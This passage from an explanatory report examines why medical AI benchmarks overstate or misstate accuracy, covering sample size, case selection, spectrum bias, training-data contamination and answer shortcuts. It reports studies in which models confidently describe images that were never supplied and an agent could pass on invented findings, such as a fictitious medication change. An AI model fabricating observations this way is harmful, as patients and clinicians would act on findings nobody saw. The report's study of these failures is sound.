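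Selective publication can have the same effect even if no team picks out its best result. When 49 teams competed to detect depression from brain scans, they reached 60% to 65% accuracy on a large test set, but many smaller published studies had reported 80% or more. Flint and colleagues argue that small studies can overestimate or underestimate accuracy, and that those with disappointing results are less likely to be published. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports a similar pattern, with lower accuracy in larger studies of both first-episode psychosis and established schizophrenia.

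Publication bias may not skew small studies of language models. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* pooled 36 studies and found no sign that the small ones reported unusual results. But licensing exams are ready-made and often have hundreds of questions, so luck affects their results less than it affects results from a few dozen home-made cases. Nobody seems to have run the same check on studies of medical agents, so publication bias there is plausible but unmeasured.

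### Why the real excess is usually smaller

The 13-point excess was calculated as if the ten variants succeed and fail independently, but real variants face the same cases and usually share the same underlying model. All ten will probably fail the very hard cases and get the easy ones right, so their scores rise and fall together and the best score is closer to the average. With a correlation of 0.5 between the variants' scores, the excess would shrink from about 13 points to about 9.

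Mania and colleagues measured this overlap in 66 image classifiers. Pairs of classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models also often chose the same wrong answer, and that the more accurate ones agreed more. Yang and Chen calculated that 27 related variants call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are.

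Testing every variant on the same cases does not correct for an unrepresentative sample of patients. If the twenty cases happen to be easy, all ten variants score too high, and their agreement may even look reassuring. This ordinary sampling error can matter more than the bias from selecting the best variant. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model on a public leaderboard was better than the model ranked just below it. The evidence was too weak for 391 of them, even before any allowance for hidden variants.

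### One run per case

An agent may also answer the same case differently each time it runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can lead an agent to a different search, a different result and a different plan.

A single run per case cannot show how consistent an agent is. One agent might always get the same 18 of 20 patients right and always fail the other two, while another has a 90% chance of being right about any patient on any run. Both average 90% on a single attempt, a measure researchers call pass@1. But the share of patients an agent gets right in all of three attempts, called pass^3, is 90% for the first agent and only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) for the second. A hospital might learn which patients the first agent fails and keep it away from them, but it could not do that with the second, whose failures vary from run to run.

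Some medical systems give much more consistent answers than others. *ALLMTS* (2026) presents a system for deciding how urgently patients need care and tests it ten times on each of 50 scenarios. The system was right all ten times on 47 of them. A comparison model that searched the web changed its answer between runs on 13.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, the record-system test described earlier, five times with identical inputs, and compared the agent's orders as well as its scores. With one small model at a fairly random setting, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the agent placed any. In 26 of those tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. Yet it failed 22 of the 43 on every run, which shows that a score can stay the same while the orders change. Both models tested were small and passed less than a third of the tasks, so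 these rates probably do not apply to the best current agents.

Scores on larger tests also vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt (pass@1), but only 15.5% on all five of five attempts. Scores still varied when the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. With twenty tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation between runs for the same agents would be five times as large, or up to about nine percentage points.

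Running each case more than once makes a score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. An interval from a single run already allows for both, though it can't separate them. Extra runs reduce only the second part, so running twenty patients five times each doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of patients. In Miller's worked example, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

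Most medical studies, like the oncology one, don't repeat their cases. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* found no repeat runs in 71% of the studies that professionals graded. Suh and colleagues found that only 56 of 246 radiology studies stated how many times the researchers ran each query.

### What twenty cases can settle

Small tests are still worth running, because some differences are too large for chance to explain. The oncology agent supplied 95 of the 109 points that the graders expected, and GPT-4 without tools supplied 33. Suppose, pessimistically, that each model gets either all of a patient's points or none, so that the 109 points count as only twenty observations. The Wilson intervals are then 67% to 96% for the agent and 15% to 52% for GPT-4. They do not overlap, so the agent's lead is real. Testing more patients would narrow the intervals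 but would not show why the agent did better.

A small test can also expose a failure. If an agent orders a drug for the wrong patient once in twenty cases, its developers have something to fix, however wide the confidence interval. Twenty cases can even cast doubt on a claim that an agent harms only one patient in a hundred. If that were the real rate, two or more harmful answers would occur in only 1.7% of such tests, so seeing two would be strong evidence that the rate is higher. Supporting the claim would take far more cases. By the rule of three, the agent would have to handle about 300 patients without harming any of them.

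## How the cases are chosen

The confidence intervals in the last section assume that the cases are a random sample of the patients the agent will treat. Researchers rarely choose cases this way. They usually write the cases themselves, take them from textbooks and journals, or search a hospital database for records that meet certain conditions. Each method favours some kinds of patient over others, and adding more cases from the same source will not correct that.

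### Where the cases come from

Most tests of medical language models use no real patient data. In *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, Bedi, Liu and colleagues sorted 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024 by the data they used. The published version of this preprint, the *JAMA* review mentioned earlier, found that only 5% of studies used real patient data. The rest used material such as exam questions, vignettes and questions written by experts.

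The share of studies using real patient data has probably risen since. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 studies up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. The two reviews searched and sorted the literature differently, which may account for some of the rise from 5% to 23%. In eye medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 24.1% of 187 studies used real patient data. Another 25.7% did not describe their methods well enough for the reviewers to tell whether they did.

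The source of the cases matters because people select cases for different purposes. The writer of an invented case usually starts from a diagnosis and adds symptoms and results to suit it, so the findings tend to support that diagnosis. An exam question needs one answer that nobody can reasonably dispute, which rules out many of the patients doctors disagree about. Journals publish case reports because the patients are unusual. Hospital records come closest to ordinary practice, unless researchers discard the untidy ones.

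*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists where 30 studies comparing language models with clinicians got their cases. The totals below come from grouping that list by source.

| Source of the cases | Studies | Cases in total | Median cases per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 5 | 225 | 30 |
| Published case reports | 10 | 724 | 48.5 |
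| Records of patient visits | 13 | 3,620 | 109 |

One of the remaining two studies mixed written and published cases, and the list does not make the other's source clear.

The scores don't fall from the top of this table to the bottom, as they would if invented cases were always easy and real ones always hard. The best model in each study named the right diagnosis first in 53% to 64% of the researchers' own cases, 25% to 98% of the published ones and 40% to 81% of the visit records. The studies used different models in different specialties, so the ranges are weak evidence of how the source alone affects scores.

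The clinicians' scores are a better guide to how hard the cases were. Two of the studies came from the same Japanese group and compared a model with doctors in general internal medicine. On 30 vignettes that the researchers had written about common complaints, the doctors put the right diagnosis first 93.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 53.3% of the time. On 52 vignettes taken from published case reports, the doctors scored 50% and GPT-4 scored 60%. AI therefore looks far behind doctors in the first study and ahead of them in the second. GPT-4 is a better model, which explains some of the change, but the doctors' score also dropped by 43 points, almost certainly because the second set of cases was much harder.

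### Clear-cut patients and spectrum bias

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in medical research in 1978. They warned that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Their examples were two tests that had seemed promising but then disappointed doctors. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein whose level rises in some cancers. Researchers now call the problem spectrum bias, although *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* notes that the 1978 paper did not use that term.

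Suppose researchers try out a blood test for bowel cancer on people with advanced tumours and on healthy volunteers. The first group has high levels of the protein the test measures and the second has low levels, so the test separates them almost perfectly. Doctors will use it on people with small tumours and on people whose bowels are inflamed for some other reason. Protein levels in these two groups overlap, so the same test separates them less well. A University of California teaching text, *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, warns that researchers who recruit the sick and the well separately often end up with people whose condition is more obvious than it would be in practice.

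In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) used 184 studies of 218 tests to measure how much such flaws inflate results. They compared results using the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. If a test correctly classifies 80% of the sick and 80% of the well, the odds of a positive result are 4 (0.8/0.2) for the sick and 0.25 (0.2/0.8) for the well, so the ratio is 16.

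Studies that did not describe their patients reported ratios 1.4 times as high as studies that did. Ratios were 1.3 times as high when the people establishing the true diagnosis already knew the test's result, and 1.7 times as high when the study gave no criteria for the test. Each flaw alone has a small effect on accuracy. A 1.4-fold increase in the ratio, from 16 to 22.4, makes a test that is 80% accurate look 83% accurate. But if the effects multiply, a study with all three flaws would report about 88% for the same test. Lijmer and colleagues conclude that studies are especially at risk of overestimating accuracy if they include unrepresentative patients or apply different reference standards to different patients.

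These were conventional tests with a yes-or-no result, so the figures don't transfer directly to an agent that chooses among hundreds of diseases. The principle still applies, and vignette sets often have an extreme form of the problem because every patient has the disease the case is about. An agent that never concludes that a patient has nothing serious loses no marks on such a set, but in a clinic it would send many healthy people for scans and biopsies.

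### The arithmetic of case mix

The effect of case mix, described earlier, follows from a simple formula. An agent's expected accuracy is a weighted average over the types of patient:

expected accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ

Here s is the share of patients of each type, a is the agent's accuracy on that type, and the shares add up to 1.

Take again an agent that is right about 95% of textbook patients and 60% of those who are atypical or have several illnesses at once. On a test set in which 80% of the patients are textbook cases, it will score

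0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

In a clinic where only 30% are textbook cases, it will be right

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%

of the time. The drop of 17.5 points is the change in the share of textbook patients (50 points) multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the two types (35 points). An agent that handled both types equally well would lose nothing by moving to the clinic.

A hospital could use this formula to predict how an agent would perform on its own patients if the developers reported accuracy separately for each type of patient. But estimates from a small test would be nearly useless. A set of twenty cases with the 80/20 split has only four atypical patients. If the agent gets three of them right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on atypical patients runs from 19% to 99%.

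The formula also assumes that patients of a given type are equally hard in the test and in the clinic. An "atypical" vignette may have one odd feature, while an atypical patient in the clinic has five. If the test leaves out a type, the formula has no accuracy figure for it. The oncology agent's twenty fictional patients, for instance, mostly had cancers of the digestive system, so its score is little guide to how it would perform on lung cancer.

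### Filtering for tidy records

Researchers who start with real patients often remove difficult cases, usually because they can't mark an answer without knowing the right one. They keep patients with a confirmed diagnosis, which excludes those whom doctors haven't managed to diagnose. Shan and colleagues rated 20 of their 30 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the diagnoses were already known.

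Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) are unusually open about how they chose the cases for *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*. They took 56 cases from a Chinese database of peer-reviewed clinical cases. Half of the patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and half had relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease. Each case had to include a detailed history, an examination and test results, and they excluded patients with other significant illnesses that might confuse the diagnosis. They acknowledge that the models may have scored higher on these cases than they would with unselected patients.

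Rules like these would exclude Ruth Hallam, the invented patient with the faxed letter. She has both heart failure and kidney disease, and the laboratory rejected her potassium sample.

Nobody tested the models on the excluded patients, so the effect of removing them is unknown. The study does give some idea of how much complete records help, because the models received each case in stages. They first saw the history and ranked three diagnoses by likelihood, then saw further findings and gave a final answer. For the rare disease, the best model, Doubao, ranked the right diagnosis first in 10 of 28 cases at the first stage and gave it as the final answer in 22. DeepSeek went from 9 to 20. For COPD, the number of correct cases changed by no more than two for any of the four models. If a patient's results are missing from the record or not back yet, the agent may have only the kind of information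 given at the first stage, where it is much weaker on unusual diseases.

The half-and-half split, by contrast, lowers the overall scores. Another model, Kimi, got 26 of the 28 COPD cases right but only 7 of the 28 rare ones, for 59% overall. If it did equally well in a clinic where COPD patients outnumbered the rare ones by a thousand to one, it would get about 93% of patients right. Doubao scored 84% overall, 25 points more than Kimi, but got one fewer COPD case right. A hospital choosing between the two would therefore need to know which patients it wanted help with.

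The split also makes the weakest score look better than it is. Leftdoctor GPT, the only one of the four models built for health care, got 55% of the cases right, but a program that answered "COPD" every time would have got 50%.

### A thousand random admissions

Another approach is to pick patients at random, as Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) did in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*. They used 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital records. These patients were very different from those in Wang's study, with an average of 14.4 diagnostic codes each and as many as 39. The task was to list each patient's diagnoses, and the best model, Gemini 2.5, found 97.4% of them.

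This is weaker evidence that models can cope with complicated patients than it first appears, because only the patients were chosen at random, not the diagnoses. The bills for the 1,000 admissions contained 14,403 codes, and Gemini's score covers only 5,921 of them. The score leaves out the other 8,482, either because the data did not contain enough to infer them or because they were not diagnoses.

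Many of these exclusions are fair. Hospitals have codes for homelessness and unemployment, which no model should have to diagnose. The data also lacked medication lists, medical histories, physical examinations and heart tracings, so a model could not detect an irregular heartbeat such as atrial fibrillation. But doctors normally have that information, and for a patient like Ruth the medication list is the most important part of the record. The extracts were also short, with a median of 694 words and a limit of 1,000.

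The exclusions are more troubling because a model always got credit for a diagnosis it found, but a diagnosis it overlooked might not count against it. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers. For each code, it first checked whether the model under test had listed that diagnosis or a closely related one, which counted as a hit. If not, GPT-4.1 then checked whether the data contained enough to infer the diagnosis. It recorded a miss if the data did, and otherwise dropped the diagnosis from the score.

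As a result, each model had a different denominator. The weakest, o4-mini, scored 91.8%, from 4,630 hits out of 5,045 diagnoses. Gemini had 5,767 hits, so at least 722 of them were diagnoses missing from o4-mini's denominator. Measured against Gemini's 5,921 diagnoses, o4-mini would have scored 78% at most. Gemini's score is presumably inflated in the same way, but measuring by how much would require a fixed list of the diagnoses a good doctor could have made from the same data.

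Scores also depended on which model did the marking. With the same prompt and settings, one version of GPT-4o scored at least 99.3% when the older GPT-4 Turbo marked its answers and 93.0% when GPT-4.1 did. Sarvari and Al-fagih, who both work for the company Rhazes AI, describe GPT-4 Turbo as a lenient grader and say that no human reviewed the marking. They did not penalise wrong suggestions, because a bill does not list every condition a patient has. A model could therefore improve its score by naming more diseases, up to a generous limit on answer length.

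Random selection removed one source of bias, since nobody picked patients who suited the models. The result shows that recent models can recognise many common conditions, such as heart failure, anaemia and diabetes, in a short extract about a very sick patient, but not that they find 97% of such a patient's conditions.

### When the cases are harder than the clinic

The choice of cases can also make a model look worse than it would in everyday use. Journals have little reason to publish a report on an ordinary chest infection, so a test set made from case reports is full of rare and baffling illnesses. Sarvari and Al-fagih describe an earlier study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 87.2% of 109 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Its shortlist of possible diagnoses included the right one for only 47 of 63 published case reports (75%), even though a shortlist allows several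 guesses.

Language models scored much lower on a far bigger set of published cases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) collected 5,213 published cases of genetic disease, covering 378 conditions. Experts had already converted each patient's signs and symptoms into standard terms, and a program turned these into a short description. The best of the seven language models tested, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, ranked the right diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases and among its top ten in 36.8%, which was less accurate than older diagnostic software.

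With more than 5,000 cases, sampling error is small. The standard 95% interval around 23.6% is about one percentage point either way, or somewhat wider if similar cases from the same publication are counted as a group. But this precision applies only to published patients with rare genetic diseases, and few patients in a general clinic are like them.

Easier cases can raise scores considerably. Reese and colleagues cite another study of genetic diseases, whose researchers wrote 63 "textbook-like descriptions" with two to five characteristic features each. Language models listed the right diagnosis in their top ten 81% to 89% of the time. The models and the marking also differed, so the cases don't explain the whole gap of more than 40 points. Still, an invented patient with only the classic features of a disease is easier to diagnose than a real one who lacks some of them and has others that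 don't fit.

The models received no genetic results, which doctors would normally order for such patients, so the 23.6% is not a general measure of how well language models diagnose, or even of how they would do in a genetics clinic. Exomiser, an older program that some of the team helped to develop, did better with the same limited information, but still ranked the right diagnosis first in only 35.5% of cases. On a different set of 4,877 patients, for whom it also had genetic data, it ranked the right gene first 82.6% of the time. The missing genetic data therefore probably explains much of the difficulty. Newer language models may also do better than o1-preview.

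The case-mix formula shows how a score like this affects overall accuracy. Suppose one patient in twenty at a clinic has a rare genetic disease, and an agent is right about 23.6% of these patients and 90% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy will be 0.05 × 23.6% + 0.95 × 90%, or about 87%. A test made only of case reports would make the agent look far less accurate than this, but leaving them out entirely would miss its worst weakness. The overall figure also hides that the agent is wrong about three-quarters of the patients with rare diseases, who often wait five to seven years for a diagnosis and may need its help most.

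## Test cases seen in training and answers guessed without the images

Many of the published case reports used to make tests hard are also on the internet, where AI companies collect much of their training text. If a model was trained on a report that included the final diagnosis, the test case requires much less reasoning. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains test cases or close copies of them. Contamination can raise a model's score without improving its performance on new patients.

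If Ruth Hallam's vignette were turned into a multiple-choice question, a model could get it right in three ways that would not help with the next patient. Her case and its answer might have been in the training data. The training data might instead have included a close variant, such as an older exam question about another woman on the same two drugs, or the article that the case writer worked from. Or the wording might reveal the answer, for example if the correct option were twice as long as the others. A cue that lets a model answer correctly without the skill the test is meant to measure is called a shortcut.

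Training cases that are close variants of test cases are hard to judge. Medical students also learn from old cases, and it is fine for a model to have read that lisinopril and spironolactone raise potassium. It is a problem if the model has memorized the answer to a familiar case and gives it even when the facts have changed.

### What recall adds to a score

If a model recalls a share c of the test cases perfectly and has a true accuracy of a on the rest, its expected score is

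c + (1 − c) × a.

If a model recalls the correct answers to 30% of cases and its true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy will be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5%. In a set of twenty cases, recalling just six is enough to produce this increase.

The excess of 7.5 points is c × (1 − a), because recall helps only with cases the model would otherwise have got wrong. The same six cases would add 15 points to the score of a model that is right half the time, but only 1.5 points if it is right 95% of the time. Contamination therefore raises weak models' scores most, and it can reverse a ranking. The model with a true accuracy of 75% would score 82.5% and rank above an uncontaminated one with a true accuracy of 80%.

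The model would have to recall twelve of the twenty cases to raise its score from 75% to 90%, so a few leaked cases are unlikely to explain a 90% score by themselves. They are also hard to notice, because an excess of 7.5 points is well inside the confidence interval for twenty cases.

### Old images in the oncology study

The Dresden team wrote the oncology agent's twenty vignettes itself, so GPT-4 cannot have memorised them word for word. But GPT-4 had probably read many similar cases, which could still help it answer, and a vignette's text can reveal part of the answer, as the box coordinates did in Ms. Xing's case.

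The agent received scans that GPT-4 Vision may have seen in training. It also received microscope slides from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour samples. Its slide classifiers had been trained on the same archive.

A classifier tends to do better on slides from the archive it was trained on, even slides it has never seen, because the same hospitals stained and scanned the training slides. In this study the shared archive probably did little to raise the 91.0%, since the graders accepted the classifiers' predictions even where a laboratory test contradicted them. The shared archive matters more to a hospital that wants to run those classifiers on its own slides.

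GPT-4 supplied less than a third of the expected points when it had only the vignettes' text, so the text does not seem to have revealed much about the answers overall.

### Looking for leaked cases

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to search the web instead. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* used 298 radiology questions from past exam banks and public teaching material, and spot checks found some of them online word for word or nearly so. Finding a question online does not prove that a particular model trained on it, and failing to find it is only weak evidence that the model did not, because exam questions also circulate in books and behind paywalls,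 and word-matching searches miss translations and paraphrases.

A completion test needs no access to the training data. The researcher gives the model the first half of a case and checks whether it can produce the second half. If the model reproduces a long and distinctive passage exactly, the text was almost certainly in its training data. A failure is hard to interpret, because the model may have retained the diagnosis but not the wording, or its developers may have trained it not to repeat documents verbatim.

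Researchers can also paraphrase the cases and see whether the score drops. A drop suggests that the model relied on the exact wording, although the paraphrase may have accidentally removed a useful clue. Even if the score doesn't change, the model may have seen the cases in training and recognised an unusual story despite the new wording.

Finally, researchers can test a model on cases written after its training ended. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models the January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models came out before the exams took place, so they cannot have trained on the questions. The best model still answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly.

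*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* used exam dates in a similar way, together with the models' reported training cut-offs, and found no evidence of a substantial effect from direct contamination. It could not rule out exposure through paraphrased study materials. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that memorised questions account for most of strong models' exam scores. They provide less evidence about published case reports, which are more distinctive and so perhaps easier to memorise.

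Comparing scores on questions published before and after a model's training cutoff cannot fully show whether the model saw the old ones in training. Examiners return to the same topics and may reuse old questions with small changes, so the new questions may still resemble ones in the training data. The new questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which could itself change the scores.

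With only twenty cases, comparing results on old and new ones is nearly useless for detecting whether a leak affected them. Suppose six cases have leaked and the model gets 16 of the twenty right, including all six. Even if the leak made no difference and chance alone decided which 16 the model got right, all six would be among them 21% of the time.

### Taking the images away

To detect shortcuts, researchers need a different kind of test, in which they remove something the model should need, such as the image in a question about a scan or photograph, and see whether it can still answer. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of studies that deliberately altered models' inputs, found that only 6% of the studies removed parts of the prompt. The radiology study with the 298 questions did not remove the images, so its results cannot show how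 much they contributed.

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 tested leading models on a series of such changes. The figures here come from an earlier version of the study, which tested GPT-5 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken. The questions came from image-based quizzes in the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). The researchers also identified 175 *NEJM* questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image.

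| Questions given to GPT-5 | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,141 from *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 743 from *NEJM* | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 from *NEJM* that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, options reordered | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| The same 175, one wrong option replaced | 69.7% | 33.1% |
| The same 175, all four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-5's score on the *JAMA* questions fell by less than four points when the images were removed. Clinicians who rated the question sets for the study also judged that the text was enough to answer most of the *JAMA* questions. A high score on them may reflect good medical reasoning, but it is very little evidence that a model can read images.

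The results on the 175 questions that need the image are more surprising. Guessing among five options would give 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. The Wilson interval is 31% to 45%, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored almost the same as GPT-5. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer without the image, which would have been the right thing to do in a clinic.

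Newer models also sometimes answer questions about images correctly without seeing them. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found that questions with images were harder for the models. The odds of a correct answer were 0.33 times those for other questions when the models received the image and 0.11 times when they did not. For a model that answers 95% of the other questions correctly, those ratios would mean about 86% with the image and 68% without it.

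### Images that nobody supplied

Refusals like GPT-4o's seem to have become rarer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to several leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching an image or mentioning that it was missing. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions like those commonly used in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

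The invented findings tended to indicate serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five types of image that did not exist (brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph), 200 times for each type. Its most common answers included heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas.

For an agent, this is a practical danger as well as a problem with test scores. If an image fails to upload halfway through a task, the agent can pass a confident description of it to the next step without having seen it. Ruth's faxed letter is a scanned image, and if it failed to load, such an agent could invent a medication change that her doctor would have no obvious reason to doubt.

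Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores without the images.

That figure somewhat overstates the problem because it ignores how many answers guessing alone would get right. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about scans. A model that gets 67% of them right with the scans could keep three-quarters of its score without them by guessing at random.

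A fairer comparison subtracts the score expected from random guessing, which is 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its score, or 52% after subtracting 20 points from each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8% with images and 37.9% without, and kept only 31% after the same subtraction. Gemini 3 Pro's higher score therefore depended more on the images.

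Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on the public questions from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Without seeing the images, it beat every leading multimodal model on the benchmark's hidden test questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The base model came out a year before the benchmark, and the final test questions were private, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. It had learned from half a million practice questions from the same source how the people and programs that produced ReXVQA tend to write correct answers. The radiologists had no such practice, so the comparison was hardly fair to them, but a model should not be able to outscore them on a test of X-ray reading without seeing the X-rays.

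Many benchmark builders screen out questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This probably misses some of them, because GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when researchers told it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that they had learned its patterns, or some of its questions, in training.

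Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without its image. With three models, this removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of a set of microscopy questions. But not all of those questions were flawed. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently at random would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), and the filter would delete those questions.

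The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard, because it keeps those that the models answer incorrectly from the text alone. On the filtered microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images provided, below the guessing rate. The researchers acknowledge that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

### Changing the options

The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found that always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6% on the Spanish exams, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. They found no clear sign that the models relied on length or the other surface features they measured, and choosing the longest option cannot explain a score of 94.8%.

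When the *Nature Medicine* researchers shuffled the options on their 175 questions, GPT-5's score without the images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, or ten fewer correct answers. Its score with the images rose slightly. The order of the options may therefore have helped it guess, but ten questions is a small difference, and o4-mini's score without the images did not change.

Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. As the researchers swapped in new ones, GPT-5's score without images fell to exactly the guessing rate, while its score with images rose to 90.9%. A model that simply remembered the answer should have kept choosing it, since the correct option was still there, so this result counts against memorisation as the main explanation. More likely, something about the original set of options had helped the model.

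Another way to test for pattern-matching is to remove the correct option. Bedi, who led the review of 519 studies described earlier, and colleagues did this on 68 questions, replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers". In one question, the answer they replaced was "Reassurance". PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* reports that all six models tested did worse on the altered questions. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old.

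A model that had only learned to associate a familiar story with a familiar phrase would fail this test. But the new question is also harder even for someone who understands it, because choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option. The models may also have learned that "none" is rarely the right answer on exams. Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase would give a useful comparison, as would giving the altered questions to doctors.

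*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a test that alters questions from MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions. The test covers 16 models and alters only the questions that each model first answered correctly, so some decline is inevitable. A model that knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options will get about 85 right. If it is given those 85 again, unaltered, and guesses afresh, it will get about 81 right, or 96%. Only a fall below that level is evidence that the alterations lowered the score, so a test like this needs a second run of the original questions.

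### Changing the image

Removing an image shows whether a model can answer without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it has one. Researchers can test this by keeping the text the same and supplying a different image that changes the right answer.

In the *Nature Medicine* study, the researchers replaced the original picture with one that supported a previously wrong option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Both still did far better than guessing, so they were not ignoring the pictures. Some of their mistakes may have been reasonable, because the unchanged written history might still have fitted the original disease better. The cleanest test would use questions whose text fits both answers equally well.

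In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray, sometimes with the same answer and sometimes with the opposite answer. They also covered either the area a radiologist had marked or an equally large area elsewhere. If a model is reading the X-ray properly, covering the marked area should affect its answer more than covering the other area.

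One model answered "yes" whatever it received. Another changed its answers, but not in line with what the X-rays showed. Four systems did use the image, but when Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in an X-ray with the opposite answer, these systems kept about half of the answers that had been correct, so the X-ray had not decided those answers. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models, which may do better.

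Changing the question instead of the image can expose a model that agrees with everything. Yan, He and colleagues (2025) paired medical image questions with adversarial counterparts, and the accuracy of six older models dropped sharply. If the answer to one question in each pair is "yes" and the answer to the other is "no", a model that always says "yes" gets half of the questions right but never both in a pair, while random guessing gets both right a quarter of the time.

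Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for these tests. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real images and their descriptions of missing ones. The *Nature Medicine* researchers also read models' reasoning and found that models justified some correct answers with features that were not in the picture.

### Clinical knowledge or a shortcut?

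Scoring above chance without an image may often reflect sound medical reasoning. If a 70-year-old smoker has been losing weight and coughing blood, a doctor will suspect lung cancer before seeing the X-ray. Statisticians call such an expectation a prior, and a model without it would diagnose less accurately. Asadi and colleagues accept that medicine's reliance on statistics may partly explain why medical benchmarks were especially easy to answer without images. They do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

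The reply is fair for questions on topics with a long written history, and it probably explains much of GPT-5's 82.9% on the *JAMA* set. It is less convincing for the small Qwen model, which had to learn from the benchmark's own training questions. Some of what that model learned was how those questions were put together, which would not help with a new patient, who does not come with answer options written by the same people.

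Removing the image cannot show whether a model used clinical knowledge or a shortcut, because either can produce the right answer without the image. The other changes can help tell them apart, since each blocks some ways of reaching the right answer but not others.

| Change | A recalled answer | A cue in the options | Knowledge applied to the text | Reading the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Still works | Still works | Still works in part | Fails |
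| Reorder the options | Works, unless the model recalls only a letter | Fails if the cue is position | Still works | Still works |
| Remove the patient's history and the image, keep the options | May still work | Still works | Fails | Fails |
| Change a fact in the history so that another answer is right | Fails | Fails | Still works | Depends on the question |
| Swap in an image that makes another answer right | Fails | Fails | Fails | Still works |

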